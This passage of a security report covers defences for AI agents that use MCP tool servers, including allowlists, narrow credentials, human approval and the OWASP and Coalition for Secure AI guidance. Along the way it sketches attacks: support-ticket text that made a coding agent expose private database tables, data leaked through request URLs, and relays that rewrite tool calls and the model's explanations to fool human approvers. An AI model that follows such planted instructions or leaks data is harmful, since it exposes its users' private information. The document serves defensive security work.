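Large shared services are a similar weakness. If the list includes a site where anyone can store files, an attacker can open an account there to receive leaked data. An agent that is only allowed to read web pages can also leak data by including it in the address it requests. The firewall also can't stop a relay from copying secrets, because the agent has to send its prompts to the relay.

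The main drawback is maintaining the list of allowed destinations. A mail agent may need only two or three, but a coding agent needs package registries, documentation and source code from many sites. A useful list is nearly impossible for a research agent that browses freely. It is safer to give that agent no access to private data and run sensitive tasks in a separate agent.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

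Narrow credentials reduce reliance on premise 5, since a call cannot use authority the agent does not have. They also limit the damage if a relay or a malicious update steals them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing write access when an agent only needs to read, and limiting tokens to particular resources or tool arguments.

The guidance cites a demonstration with Supabase, a database service. Text in a support ticket could make a coding tool such as Cursor reveal private tables, because the connected MCP server had direct access to the whole database. If the server's credential had covered only the ticket table, the same text would have exposed much less.

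Short-lived tokens help when a thief is slow to use them. A one-hour token might have expired before the attacker in the October LiteLLM incident began testing stolen credentials, but it would still work for an automated program that used it within seconds of stealing it.

These measures take work to set up and depend on what the other service offers. If the service issues only a single key with full access, the operator cannot restrict that key and may need a separate account with less data. A narrow credential also does not prevent misuse within its limits, so an agent that is allowed to send mail can still send the wrong message.

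Crosley adds that operators should keep secrets out of prompts and tool results that pass through a relay, and replace any credential that has passed through a relay they later distrust. These steps are the main protection against a relay that reads traffic without altering it.

### Human approval

A person who approves each risky call can catch some failures of premises 2 and 5, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account. But too many prompts lead people to approve without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions, software installations and messages to outsiders.

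Approval prompts give no protection if the user turns them off, as in most of the Codex sessions that reached Liu and colleagues' decoy relays. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that a company either lock the setting so that ordinary users cannot disable the prompt, or have the MCP server ask for confirmation. The server's request does not pass through the model relay, and it can describe the action the server is about to take. Operators can add this confirmation without anyone else's cooperation only on servers they run themselves.

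An attentive person can still approve an altered tool call, because a relay can rewrite the model's explanation to match it. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, human approval only about halved the success rate of attacks that spread between servers, so it should not be the only protection.

### Which risks each party can address

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a Top 10 for MCP. *Where Does MCP Security End?*, by Krakauer and Schaad, assigns each of the ten to the place where its main remedy belongs and rates how far developers can trust that remedy:

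| Who can address it | Risks | Confidence in the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The server's developer | Exposed tokens and secrets; permissions that grow over time; weak authentication and authorization | High |
| The server's developer | Tampered dependencies; command injection | Medium |
| Surrounding infrastructure, such as a gateway | Missing logs; unapproved "shadow" servers | Medium |
| The protocol's designers | Poisoned tool descriptions; planted instructions that divert the agent; sharing too much in the model's context | Low |

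A remedy gets a high rating if a test can prove that it works and nobody can bypass it without finding a bug. It gets a medium rating if it works inside the server but not against threats from outside. Checking a dependency's hash rates medium because the check still passes if the package was malicious from the start. A remedy gets a low rating if an attacker can get around it with new wording or encoding, as with filters for planted instructions.

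Krakauer and Schaad compared the mapping with a commercial file-transfer server. The server's token checks worked as expected. The developers also tried to tag outside content so that the model would treat it as data, but this failed because MCP has no way to carry or recognize such tags.

The authors argue that the three risks in the last row need a change to the specification. That may not be enough, because models read instructions and data as one text and could ignore any official tags MCP added. The mapping also leaves out the host and client, where the agent's operator has most control. An operator cannot eliminate poisoned tool descriptions but can reduce the agent's authority and have the client compare tool descriptions with approved copies.

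The paper describes its ratings as independent of who applies the method, but it reports no test in which several people rated the same risks. One case study is also weak evidence for a general map. The division of responsibility is still plausible and is consistent with much of the evidence on missing logins and unsafe updates.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance and its adoption

The guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, which its board approved on 8 January 2026, covers more of the operator's side. Contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM and Amazon. Of the 34 threats it lists, 19 are conventional ones such as stolen tokens and command injection, so ordinary security practice already covers more than half.

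Both documents make server developers responsible for authentication and minimal permissions, and both recommend gateways for central logging. The coalition also recommends filters that detect prompt injection, but Krakauer and Schaad give such filters their lowest rating. Luo and colleagues' results support the low rating when the attacker is a relay. A filter may still be worthwhile against cruder attacks if the operator does not depend on it.

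The coalition does not rank its recommendations by cost or effect, and few small teams could manage some of them, such as running both MCP clients and servers in protected hardware. The document predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, so its advice on sessions is partly out of date.

Neither document measures how many organizations use these controls, and the evidence from other studies is indirect. Many of the remote servers that Zhou and colleagues reached required no credential, and most servers in Corelight's review fetched dependencies from a public registry when installed as recommended. The file-transfer company in *Where Does MCP Security End?* left gateway controls to its customers and dropped a feature for masking sensitive fields because it made the product less useful. These samples differ too much to combine into a rate, but they make it unwise to assume that a server or its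 operator follows the guidance.

### Controls and the five premises

In the table, "removes" means the operator no longer has to rely on the premise for the named part of the path. "Limits" means the premise can still fail, but the failure is likely to do less harm. The table includes lockfiles and Origin checks because an operator can use them on local servers without the other side's cooperation.

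| Control | 1. Secure connection to the intended party | 2. Messages forwarded unchanged | 3. Same reading everywhere | 4. Tools unchanged since approval | 5. Only the intended authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct provider connection | No | Removes, between model and agent | Limits, with one parser fewer | No | No |
| Self-run relay | No | Limits, by replacing an unknown operator | No | No | No |
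| Policy gate | No | Limits obvious attacks | Only if it checks the call that will run | No | Limits unlisted downloads and packages |
| Anomaly screening | No | Flags some changes | No | No | No |
| Append-only log | Helps investigation | Helps investigation | Helps investigation | Helps investigation | Helps investigation |
| Sandbox | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits, for local servers | Limits |
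| Limits on outgoing connections | No | Limits | Limits | Limits, for local servers | Limits |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits the value of a stolen token | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Human approval | No | Catches visible changes | Only if the screen shows the call that will run | No | Catches some misuse |
| Lockfiles with hashes | No | No | No | Removes, for installed packages | No |
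| Origin checks | Removes, for web pages that try to reach local servers | No | No | No | No |
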